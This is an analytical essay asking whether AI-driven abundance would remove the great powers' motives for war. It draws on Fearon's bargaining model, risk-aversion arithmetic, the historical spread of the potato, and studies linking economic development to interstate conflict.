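# Would AI-driven abundance remove the motives for great-power war?

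## What is the claim, and why do states go to war at all?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do most of the work that people now do. Some AI researchers and company leaders think this would make the world so rich that powerful states would have little left to fight over. Their argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. In their view, AGI combined with capable robots would bring abundance, meaning that most produced goods and services would be very cheap. Land, energy and rank might still be scarce. The powerful states here are the great powers, those able to fight a major war against any other state, which today chiefly means the United States and China.

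### The claim and its proponents

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, calls the hoped-for condition "radical abundance". He explained the idea to TIME magazine's Billy Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. If AI helps people master fusion, better batteries and superconductors, he argued, energy would cost next to nothing. Cheap energy would make desalination cheap, ending water shortages, and would allow cheap rocket fuel to be made from seawater, opening the asteroids to mining over some decades. Resources would then no longer be "zero-sum", with one party's gain being another's loss. Hassabis considers scarcity "a major source of conflict", though not the only one. When Perrigo pointed out that land is finite, Hassabis granted that many things are finite today and that people will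 probably still want power, which he said politics would have to deal with. In December 2025, Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quoted him describing radical abundance as the best case he has worked towards all his life, with AGI perhaps five to ten years off.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view through different reasoning. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asked a London audience to imagine that humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. Fighting over them might then look silly, since cooperation would be the safer way to get rich. In a 2024 essay of the same name, he wrote, "Prospects for greatly expanded resources can reduce incentives for greed and conflict". The reason, roughly, is that a larger share adds little once any decent share is enormous. As the word "prospects" implies,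 the argument works only on leaders who see the expansion coming. Drexler calls competition for resources only one cause of conflict, thinks its effects would outlast it indefinitely, and regards the wish for power over others as a problem that wealth would not solve.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse apply the argument to the United States and China. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, and they picture thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wants them. They suggest that leaders who understood this might care "much less about trying to secure a marginally bigger slice" and much more about reaching the larger pie safely. By default, they expect the two countries to compete, perhaps with sabotage. But a smaller share of an enormous total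 could be worth more than either state should expect from winning the contest, in which case cooperation would be rational. They do not treat this outcome as certain, because the wealth could end up in a few hands or regulation could hold it back.

Together, these arguments make a stronger case than any one alone. Conquest would be worth less, because the conqueror's own machines could produce similar goods at home, and war would put more at risk, because the fighting could wreck or delay the greatest enrichment in history. A government that understood both points would have little reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. But it argues that the AI revolution could also leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken,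 and it judges a race between the United States and China to be profoundly dangerous.

### How much growth would it take?

Drexler's factor of a thousand is the closest thing to a threshold in this literature. At 3 percent annual growth, roughly the recent rate, world output would take more than two centuries to grow a thousandfold. At 30 percent, it would take about 26 years, and if output doubled every year, it would take about ten.

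The 30 percent figure comes from a debate about what economists call explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined it as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present pace. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Growth is superexponential when the yearly rate itself keeps rising like this, and an early lead then widens. One explanation is that new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies has since held at about 2 percent a year. AI that could replace human labor might restore the loop, since extra output could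 build more AI systems, which would supply the ideas.

Davidson took seriously the objections that no economy at the technological frontier has come near 30 percent growth, that research yields less as the easy discoveries run out, and that a few tasks that resist automation could hold back the rest of the economy. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also plausible.

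Forecasts since 2024 of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. A 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu implies that world growth would rise from 2.07 to 2.19 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the same year that growth of 30 percent or more a year was possible by the end of the decade, perhaps with several doublings in a single year. The estimate in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) falls between these. In its experiments with professionals who used language models at work, each year of progress in the models cut task time by 8 percent. If that trend continues and the economy's mix of tasks stays the same, productivity would rise by about 20 percent over ten years, or a little under 2 percent a year.

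The broadest survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), offers little support for predictions of abundance. It covered economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Respondents also forecast growth in a scenario where AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, to which economists gave an average probability of 14 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. AI experts expected 5.3 percent (Morningstar, *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*), a rate at which output would still take more than 13 years to double.

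So most of these respondents can imagine something like AGI without abundance. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to an economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI will improve. Quick progress in AI alone would therefore not settle the matter. Some economists' work supports the optimists. Karger and colleagues recount that Anton Korinek has modeled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year, and that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly replace human labor. The cautious forecasters point to past technologies, which spread slowly. There has never been an economy in which machines could do nearly everything, so nobody has data from one.

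Present growth looks ordinary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). It forecasts 2026 growth of 2.3 percent for the United States and 4.5 percent for China. AI spending is offsetting much of the economic damage from the war in the Middle East and the resulting high oil prices. But this spending is going into data centers and chips, which is still far from providing cheap goods for everyone. The gains are also uneven. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 as of April, and that the United States and China make up more than three-quarters of net demand for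 imported AI equipment.

The peace argument is best read, then, as a conditional claim that if abundance came, the great powers would lose their motives for war. A reader can doubt that abundance will come and still want to know whether the claim is true.

### Motives and causes

A motive is what a state hopes to gain by fighting, such as a province, an oilfield, or a friendlier government next door. Motives explain less about why states go to war than they seem to. The United States bought the Louisiana territory from France in 1803 and Alaska from Russia in 1867. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over the island, but the war came anyway. The United States wanted to acquire or control territory in all three cases, and it went to war only in the one where the two governments could not agree on terms.

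The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that the central puzzle about war is why states fight instead of making a deal. Fighting takes lives and costs money, so whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to accept it at the start and keep what the fighting destroyed. Listing a war's attractions therefore does not explain it, and neither does showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting is not enough either, because it does not explain why they choose war over a less destructive way of settling a dispute. From here on, the cause of a war means whatever kept the two sides from a deal that both preferred to fighting.

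### The bargaining model

If two equally strong states, A and B, fight over a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it. Each also loses 10 by fighting, whether it wins or not, so war is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each on average. Each state therefore does better with any settlement that gives it more than 40. B gets more than 40 whenever A gets less than 60, so both should prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war.

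This set of splits is the bargaining range. Its width is 20, the total the two states save by not fighting, and each split within it divides that saving differently. In Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and war costs each side $20, so the range runs from about $30 to $70.

In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, does not depend on *p*. If A would win four times out of five, the range in the example moves to between 70 and 90 but stays the same width. The weaker state gets a worse deal, but some deals are still better for both sides than war, so unequal power does not by itself make war rational.

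The result assumes that states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, can divide the prize finely, and understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor. He sets aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war and leaders who enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he thinks both matter a great deal in practice.

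What does abundance do to the range? That depends on what happens to the prize and to the costs.

| Case | Prize | Cost of war to each side | A's part in splits that beat war | Width as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 40 to 60 | 20% |
| Prize grows, costs stay | 1,000 | 10 | 490 to 510 | 2% |
| Prize and costs grow in step | 1,000 | 100 | 400 to 600 | 20% |
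| Prize loses most of its value | 20 | 10 | 0 to 20 | 100% |

The last row is the world that Hassabis and Drexler have in mind, where the prize matters so little that both states would rather give up all of it than fight. This fits Fearon's model, which measures the costs of war against the stakes. When two states see little to gain from beating each other, the relative cost of war is high even if a war would do little damage. The worrying row is the one in which the prize grows but the costs don't. If growth makes the prize ten times as valuable while war costs the same, the room for agreement shrinks from 20 percent of the prize to 2 percent. If costs rise in proportion to the prize, it stays at 20 percent.

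Perfectly informed states that could trust each other would find a settlement even within a narrow range, but a narrow range leaves little margin for anything else that goes wrong. Suppose that whichever state attacks first wins 52 percent of the time, and that war costs each side 10. With a prize of 100, attacking first is worth 42 to each side, so an even split easily satisfies both. With a prize of 1,000, attacking first is worth 510 to each, so together they would need 1,020 to stay at peace, which is more than the whole prize.

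### How bargaining fails

If a deal always exists, something must stop states from reaching it or keeping it. Fearon finds three candidates.

One is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not. If both feel sure of victory in the starting example, each values war at 90, and no split of 100 can satisfy them both. Sharing information would help, but each side has reason to bluff to get better terms, and each knows that about the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a much better army than outsiders supposed. It could not say so convincingly, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. The Tsar's government therefore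 kept refusing to make real concessions until the Japanese cabinet chose war. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to worsen this kind of misjudgment, because nobody can count AI capability the way one counts planes or missiles.

Private information has limits as an explanation for war. Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the two sides usually know each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting, yet some wars last much longer. The explanation also fits the approach of war in 1939 badly. Britain began the 1930s unsure of what Hitler wanted, and better information brought war closer by making Britain surer that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

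A commitment problem arises when a settlement fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The islands were worth little compared with avoiding a war, but the Finns believed that Stalin would use his stronger position to press for more, and no promise of his could reassure them. The Winter War followed, though Fearon thinks both governments had wanted to avoid it. First-strike advantages create a similar problem because neither side can commit to not attacking first, though Fearon doubts that they often cause wars on their own. A shift in power also creates one, because a rising state cannot credibly promise to limit its demands once it is strong. Powell argues that all of these cases share one mechanism, a large and rapid change in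 the distribution of power.

The remaining explanation is an indivisible good, something disputed that the parties cannot or will not share or trade. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which two candidates could not readily share. Fearon thinks this is the weakest of his explanations. States can usually pay each other in money or make concessions elsewhere, and in principle they could draw lots, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done with construction contracts. In the starting example, a fair coin toss for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side, against 40 for a war. Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. Because fighting is destructive, some arrangement is always better for both sides than war, even when the good itself cannot be divided. The states lack a way to hold each other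 to that arrangement, which is again a commitment problem. Powell seems right about the logic, but governments do treat some goods as beyond trade, and Fearon notes that nationalism has made land harder to swap than it was when princes bought and sold it.

### Where abundance could make a difference

Abundance can therefore affect the chance of war by changing what states gain from winning, what they lose by fighting, and how well they can strike deals and keep them. Proponents have mostly argued about the gains, and the effect on those will vary with the prize. Cheap manufacturing lowers the value of a captured factory, but it may well raise the value of inputs that factories still need and machines cannot make.

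Abundance could also raise or lower the losses from war. A richer country has more to lose, including the growth that a war would interrupt, but a country that fights with robots may lose fewer of its people. Powell adds the cost of staying armed, which the simple model leaves out. A state may prefer one war to paying indefinitely to deter a rival, so it matters whether abundance makes deterrence cheap or just leads each side to buy more weapons.

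The effect of abundance on deals gets the least attention, and it may not clearly favor peace. When states cannot share a good, Fearon's standard remedy is for one to compensate the other with something else. Abundance makes compensation easy to provide but less tempting, because a government that already has all the goods it wants will not give up a disputed island for more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, hope that AI itself will improve bargaining. Two states might verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty, or send AI delegates that exchange secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. If these methods worked, they would reduce both bluffing and broken promises, whether or not goods had become cheap.

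## With a thousand times more to share, would a state still fight for a larger share?

Drexler claims that a larger share adds little once any decent share is enormous, and we can put numbers on this claim. It starts from the fact that more wealth usually matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists call the value someone gets from wealth its utility, and they often assume that it rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling adds the same utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 then adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million, although the second gain is a thousand times larger in dollars.

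### Drexler's argument in numbers

Suppose two states split everything equally, so each has 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total is fixed, the contest is zero-sum, and 50 percent growth hardly changes this. An equal split would then give each state 0.75, but a state that seized 90 percent would have 1.35 and leave its rival 0.15, less than a third of what the rival had before the growth.

If two states each hold half of a total of 1, and that total grows to 1,000, an equal split gives each state 500. If one state seized 900, its rival would still have 100, two hundred times what it held before. Drexler (2018) pointed out that a state that tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance that a fairer proposal would not. A state that tried to seize 900 would therefore risk its own 500 to gain another 400.

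How likely would success have to be before that risk made sense? Suppose that a failed grab wrecks the expansion and leaves the state with its old 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the state should try only if its chance of success is greater than

ln *G* / ln(1.8 *G*),

where *G* is the factor by which the total grows and ln is the natural logarithm. The upper part is the utility that a fair deal would add to today's holding, and the lower part is what a successful grab would add. When the total grows by half, the state needs a 41 percent chance of success. When it grows tenfold, the state needs 80 percent, and when it grows a thousandfold, 92 percent. Few governments could honestly claim such odds, though the Russian leaders who felt nearly certain of beating Japan in 1904 thought they had them.

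The effect on bargaining is even larger. If the total were about to grow by half, a state with an even chance of succeeding in the grab would demand at least 55 percent, so no split could satisfy two such states. If the total were about to grow a thousandfold, the same state would accept a guaranteed 2 percent, because that share would make it about 42 times richer than it is today. Both states would then prefer nearly any split to fighting.

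### What happens to the loser

These results depend heavily on what a state keeps if it tries and fails. If failure leaves it with a tenth of the new total instead of its old holding, it needs a 73 percent chance of success, whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. What it would hold after failing (a tenth), not trying (a half) or succeeding (nine-tenths) grows in proportion to the total, so growth doesn't change the chance it needs. In Drexler's argument, abundance restrains the state only because the state would lose that abundance if it were defeated.

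That assumption is reasonable for an all-out war between the United States and China. The fighting could destroy the chip plants and data centers that the growth would come from, and a victor might keep the technology to itself. A short war over an island or a border might have neither effect. If both economies kept growing through it, the loser would still end up far richer than today, and the prospect of abundance would give neither side much extra reason to hold back. So the argument applies better to all-out wars than to limited ones, though a limited war can escalate.

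Where war would bring ruin, however, states already have most of the caution that abundance could give them. Suppose that a failed grab leaves a state with a hundredth of what it has now, as a nuclear war might. Under logarithmic utility, the state would need an 89 percent chance of success for the grab to be worthwhile with no growth, and thousandfold growth raises this only to 95 percent. The United States and the Soviet Union were cautious without the prospect of enormous riches. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, they stayed out of each other's territory because each feared losing its own, however much it envied the other's.

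Damage from the war also matters, whatever the state's attitude to risk. If the war destroys more than about 44 percent of the new total, even a state certain to win 90 percent of what remains would get less than the half that a fair deal would have given it.

### One decision or many

Logarithmic utility also creates a difficulty, which Drexler acknowledges, because gaining a larger share is worth just as much in a richer world. Moving from half the total to 90 percent adds about 0.59 to utility whether the total is 1 or 1,000. That gain is small only compared with the gain from growth itself, since a thousandfold increase in the total adds about 6.9, nearly twelve times as much.

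In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler imagines someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. He thinks most people in that position would care far more about the chance to double it than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, although the formula treats the two doublings as equal. He infers that people judge outcomes relative to what they have now. His argument therefore depends on leaders facing, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion, and he grants that a series of smaller decisions would be different.

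Growth would probably come gradually. A government that looks only one year ahead would expect to lose one year's growth if it tried to seize a larger share and failed. With output growing by 30 percent a year, a 31 percent chance of success would be enough to justify the attempt, and the threshold would rise to 54 percent if output doubled every year. The threshold also depends on how much growth leaders expect. A leader who accepted the median economist's figure of 3.5 percent a year from the survey by Karger and colleagues, and expected that rate to last 25 years, would foresee output growing about 2.4-fold and would need a 59 percent chance of success.

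The restraint is strongest, then, when leaders can see the whole expansion coming but nobody has it yet, which is a reason to settle early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. While nobody knows who will first build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. The United States and China could agree in advance that the winner will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. But after winning, a state would have no incentive to share, which is the commitment problem again.

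### Would richer people pay more for safety?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people give up a larger proportion of their wealth, not just more dollars, to avoid catastrophic losses as they get richer. They support this with the index of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as their wealth grows. They write that most people's index is above 1, the value for logarithmic utility, and American federal cost-benefit guidelines assume 1.4.

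A risk-aversion index of 1.4 strengthens Drexler's argument. In the thousandfold case, the chance of success needed to justify a grab rises from 92 to 99 percent, and the growth is now worth about seventy times as much as the larger share. But a fixed index means that people are equally cautious about percentage losses at every level of wealth. If a failed grab would leave the state with a tenth of the new total, it needs an 81 percent chance of success, again regardless of how large that total is.

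A more plausible reason for caution to rise with wealth is the value of staying alive. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, but death would still take away all of it. In a simple model with an index of 1.4, a person whose income rises a thousandfold will give up at least about sixteen times as large a share of it for the same small cut in the risk of dying. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect a richer society to spend a larger share of its income on preventing global catastrophes, which could include a great-power war.

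They add that the argument holds only if enough of the wealth arrives before the dangers do. If AI produces new weapons years before it produces general prosperity, the people who decide how to use those weapons will be no richer or more careful than they are today. The argument also has less force for rulers who can escape the harm of war, because it applies to people who would share the danger. It also doesn't settle how a rich and frightened country would buy its safety. The country might pay for inspections and missile defenses, or for an arsenal that frightens its rival in turn.

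### Wants that never run out

Diminishing value fits food, housing and medicine well, because these goals are satiable: a person or a state can have enough. If a state in the example wanted only 10 units, its fair share of 500 would be more than enough, and it would have no reason to fight for 900, whatever its odds of winning. Other goals are insatiable, such as winning as many followers as possible for a religion or bringing as much territory as possible under one flag.

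Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *Convergence and Compromise* that great wealth makes insatiable goals more important, because people fill their satiable wants first and then spend further money on whatever they tire of most slowly. The argument is hopeful at first, since the wish to do good may be one of the wants that people tire of slowly. But someone might equally want to own galaxies as collector's items, build ever more shrines to their own image, or outdo a rival. Promoting an ideology can also absorb any amount of money. The amount that billionaires give away is not very encouraging. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return.

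Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* models how a person's spending shifts as they get richer. Basics such as food and shelter bring diminishing value, while a private project, in the paper's example making simulated copies of oneself, brings constant value. With the paper's numbers, a person spends the first $400 on basics and everything after that on the project, so a dictator with $100 trillion would also spend $400 on basics and the rest on the project.

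This dictator no longer has diminishing returns to wealth, which makes war more tempting. Each dollar buys as much of the project as the one before it, so the value of wealth rises in a straight line. Someone who values wealth this way is willing to gamble if the expected payoff is better than the sure one. The table gives the chance of success that would justify trying to seize 90 percent rather than accepting a fair deal for half.

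| How value rises with wealth | Total grows by half, failure leaves the old holding | Total grows a thousandfold, failure leaves the old holding | Failure leaves a tenth of the new total, at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| With the logarithm (index of 1) | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| More slowly still (index of 1.4) | 46% | 99% | 81% |

Growth raises the chance of winning that even the dictator would need before going to war, from 29 to 56 percent. But an ambitious ruler might well fight at those odds. Abundance could even make a ruler bolder, if fear of losing basic comforts had made that ruler careful.

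It is uncertain how far the shift would go. Forethought also considers a model in which people spend a fixed share of their resources on each kind of goal, and thinks this describes present behavior fairly well. For example, people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give it a larger share of their income. If resources grew a thousandfold, a ruler who behaved this way would spend a thousand times more on glory, but the share spent on glory would stay the same. Forethought suspects, though, that people with insatiable wants would end up owning most of the resources, because they accept riskier bets with higher returns. This seems less likely among states, because a government that repeatedly stakes everything, even at good odds, will eventually lose.

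Insatiable goals also make deals harder to find. When two sides want different things, each can often get nearly all of what it wants. Forethought gives the example of a large group that would be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way and a small group that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. The large group could keep the Milky Way and leave the small group every other galaxy within reach. But if two groups each want to devote everything to worship and disagree about the god, they have little to trade and can only divide the resources. Growing richer can also make a person harder to bargain with. Someone whose satiable wants are unmet will settle for having them met, but once very rich, the same person will hold out for more of whatever they can never get enough of.

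None of this makes war rational by itself. The two states in the bargaining example valued each additional part of the prize equally and still did better by settling, because both would have lost something by fighting. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, likewise argues that agents with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. In a review of economists' models of conflict, Skaperdas (2006) lists several reasons to settle, including diminishing returns, risk aversion and the destruction that fighting causes. The destruction is a reason to settle even for states that have neither diminishing returns nor risk aversion.

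### Is a state like a consumer?

All these calculations assume that a government values what it has the way a household values money. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, objects to the way scholars carry such ideas over from economics. We can ask whether the value of something flattens out as one gets more of it only if it has units in which equal steps mean equal amounts, as dollars do. Decisions in international politics usually concern things that have no such units, and O'Neill concludes that many statements about states' aversion to risk are formally meaningless. The 92 percent figure therefore applies only to a state that cares about output, which has such units, and not to one that cares about something like the survival of an allied government, which has none.

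States also want resources for the power they bring, and power depends on what the rival has. A state with 90 percent of the total has nine times as much as its rival whether the total is 1 or 1,000. If that ratio would let it dictate terms, growth doesn't make the larger share less valuable or the other side less afraid of losing it. States that settle instead of fighting may keep arming for the same reason. In the models that Skaperdas describes, the two sides first choose how much to spend on arms, which sets their chances of winning a fight, and then bargain.

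Drexler replies to some of this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He points out that some desires can be fully satisfied, and that a growing part of what people value is information, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Even people who care about their wealth ranking could keep it while everyone became rich. In the 2018 talk, he pictured the billionaires building starships while the world's poorest had only orbital spacecraft.

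He is more careful about security. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that abundance can "blunt incentives for existential gambles" but that it does not solve the problem of security. To solve that, he proposes using AI to rapidly produce defensive systems that make attack pointless, together with inspections that reveal threats without exposing other secrets. One state's wealth would then not endanger another. If he is right, defense would remove much of the motive for war that abundance seems at first to remove.

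His essay *Coercive Cooperation* scores the outcomes for two great powers at 95 each if both cooperate, 100 for a state that achieves domination and minus 100 for the state it defeats. On these scores, a gamble on domination beats cooperation only if the chance of winning is above 97.5 percent. He concedes that the gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of regaining sacred soil. If such satisfactions doubled the value of winning to 200, a chance above 65 percent would be enough.

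Under these scores, the states also have reason to mistrust each other. If one state cooperates, the other scores 100 by seizing domination and 95 by cooperating. If one seeks domination, the other would lose 100 by cooperating and may prefer to risk a contest. Each state therefore has a reason to seek domination whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Abundance has cut the gain from seizing domination to 5 points, which even a modest risk of discovery might outweigh, but it hasn't reduced the loss to a state that cooperates while its rival seeks domination.

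Drexler blames the failure to cooperate mainly on leaders who assume that secure defense is impossible and so never consider it. He also thinks that uncertainty should discourage a bid for domination. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he notes that even experts disagree about what current AI can do and that some research is secret, so no government could have good grounds for believing that its chance of winning was above 97.5 percent or that its rival was not about to pull ahead. Drexler wants analysts on both sides to draft agreements long before leaders are ready for them, so that governments will have a plan when the growth becomes obvious and a fight over resources in the South China Sea starts to look absurd.

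## Has growing wealth made states fight less so far?

The average person's income has grown more than tenfold since the early nineteenth century. If getting richer removes reasons to fight, that much growth should have visibly affected how much states fight. But peace also makes countries richer, and good government may bring both, so comparing rich countries with poor ones can mislead. The best evidence comes from a case where some places became more productive for reasons that had little to do with politics.

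### The potato as an experiment

*The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900* (Iyigun, Nunn and Qian, 2017) uses the potato's introduction to Europe to test whether a lasting rise in productivity reduces fighting. Potatoes arrived in the sixteenth century, and Europeans began growing them as a staple around 1700. An acre of potatoes yields far more calories than an acre of wheat or barley, and the plant tolerates cold better.

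Better crops could have made war either more or less likely. Cheap food makes an army easier to feed, but much of the fighting in this period was over land, and a better crop can make land less valuable. People eat only a little more when food gets cheaper, so a bigger harvest drives the price down sharply. Suppose harvests grow by 10 percent and people buy about half a percent more food for each 1 percent fall in price, which is in the middle of economists' estimates. The price must then fall by about 17 percent before people will buy the whole harvest, which sells for about 9 percent less in total than the old one did. Land loses value in proportion, so a lord gains less by seizing his neighbor's fields. Wages meanwhile rise, so people give up more income by fighting.

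The researchers divided Europe, the Near East and North Africa into squares 400 kilometers on a side and scored each one by how well its climate suited potatoes. They counted the battles in each square in every half century from 1401 to 1900, then compared how the count changed after 1700 in more and less suitable squares. Comparing changes removes the effects of lasting differences between places, such as a position on an invasion route, and of anything that altered war everywhere at once, such as better guns. They used climate instead of harvests because war helped to spread the crop. Frederick the Great of Prussia, for example, learned its value when he saw it keep peasants alive during an invasion.

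The data cover 2,477 battles in 899 wars. A battle that spanned several calendar years counts once for each year, which gives 4,916 incidents. The table shows how many fewer incidents a square had per half century after 1700 if its suitability was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between squares). The last column gives the range of plausible values (the 95 percent confidence interval).

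| Type of conflict | Average incidents per square | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.79 | −1.76 | −3.2 to −0.3 |
| Civil | 0.54 | −0.78 | −1.4 to −0.2 |
| Between states | 1.12 | −0.47 | −1.4 to +0.5 |

The overall effect is about as large as the average itself, and it appears only after 1700, as expected if potatoes caused it. The 2017 version attributes it to a fall in civil conflict, and the civil estimate is clearer than the one for wars between states. But the data are consistent with anything from a large fall to a modest rise in wars between states, so they don't show that potatoes had no effect on them. The civil and interstate figures also don't add up to the total, because almost 30 percent of the effect comes from the 7 percent of incidents that belong to neither group. The result is somewhat fragile too. It stays negative when the researchers leave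 out any one of the 25 largest wars, but without the War of the Second Coalition, fought against revolutionary France, chance could plausibly explain what remains.

Later versions don't settle the question about states. Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) report the same overall effect in a revision under the same title, but no longer separate civil from interstate conflict. The abstract of a 2020 version, reproduced in Dispatches from Turtle Island's *Potatoes For Peace* (2021), also refers only to conflict in general. The 2019 revision does give more detail on the sea battles and colonial wars excluded from the study. By its figures, these made up about a fifth of recorded battles before 1700 and nearly half afterward. So better-fed European powers may have fought less at home partly because they were fighting more elsewhere.

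The spread of the potato is still the closest thing in history to a test of the abundance argument. It mostly supports the idea that people fight less over a prize that has lost value, but it provides much less evidence about great powers. It also worked by lowering the value of the main source of wealth, and AI would do the same only if it lowered the value of whatever states then most wanted to own.

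### What rich states fight over

Modern studies repeatedly find that civil war is much rarer in richer countries, but for a long time statistical tests showed no clear link between a country's average income and whether it fought other states. In *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (2023), the political scientist Erik Gartzke explains this difference by arguing that development changes what states fight over. His argument builds on earlier work with the economist Dominic Rohner.

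Gartzke divides the things states want into resources and policies. Land, minerals and labor benefit one state only if others go without. Policies, such as how a foreign government treats its people or which side it takes in a rivalry, can suit many states at once. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fought alone for Kuwait's oil and cash, since partners would have wanted a share. The United States fought to restore Kuwait's borders and could bring in 33 other countries without reducing its own gain. As countries develop, they find it cheaper to buy resources than to seize and occupy the places that hold them, but they can also send forces further. This fits Gartzke's earlier finding that richer states fight less over territory and more often far from home over policy.

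The 2023 paper tests this indirectly by counting battle deaths. Fights over territory tend to be the bloodiest, so if richer states have moved away from them, fewer soldiers should die on both sides. If rich states were only replacing soldiers with machines, their opponents' losses should not fall and might rise. Gartzke used three datasets of disputes and wars, the longest covering 1816 to 2000, and measured development by income per person or, for earlier years, by energy use. More developed states suffered fewer battle deaths, and so did their opponents, though the drop was smaller for the opponents. The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show what any government wanted.

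*A Modern Peace?* (Chatagnier and Castelli, 2016) examines whether states fight at all. It builds on the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that industrial societies gain more by investing at home than by conquering abroad. In data from 1960 to 2007, a state with no industry had an estimated 10 to 15 percent chance each year of entering a new dispute that killed someone, compared with around 1 percent for a state with a very large industrial sector. These estimates account for income, democracy, trade and nuclear weapons. A larger service sector was also associated with fewer deadly disputes, so the move away from farming may matter more than factories themselves.

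Neither theory easily explains the two world wars, in which industrial powers fought each other. Gartzke treats them as rare fights over how the whole international system should work. But he also describes Hitler's demand for living space as a backward-looking wish for land, made just as Germans were leaving the countryside for city jobs. Chatagnier and Castelli attribute the wars to ideologies left over from an agrarian past, drawing on Schumpeter's expectation that attitudes would change more slowly than the economy. These explanations may be right, but they make the theories hard to refute, since any large war between rich states can count as an exception. There was also no full-scale war between great powers from 1960 to 2007, so the statistics come from much smaller conflicts.

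Schumpeter's delay is also a problem for the hope that AI will bring peace. If leaders take a generation or more to learn that conquest no longer serves them, and abundance arrives within a decade, they will still see conquest as worthwhile when it comes. Gartzke has a similar worry about countries now escaping poverty, which may gain the means to redraw borders before they lose the wish to. He regards Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an old-fashioned land grab by a state that had never fully developed.

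### Wealth also pays for war

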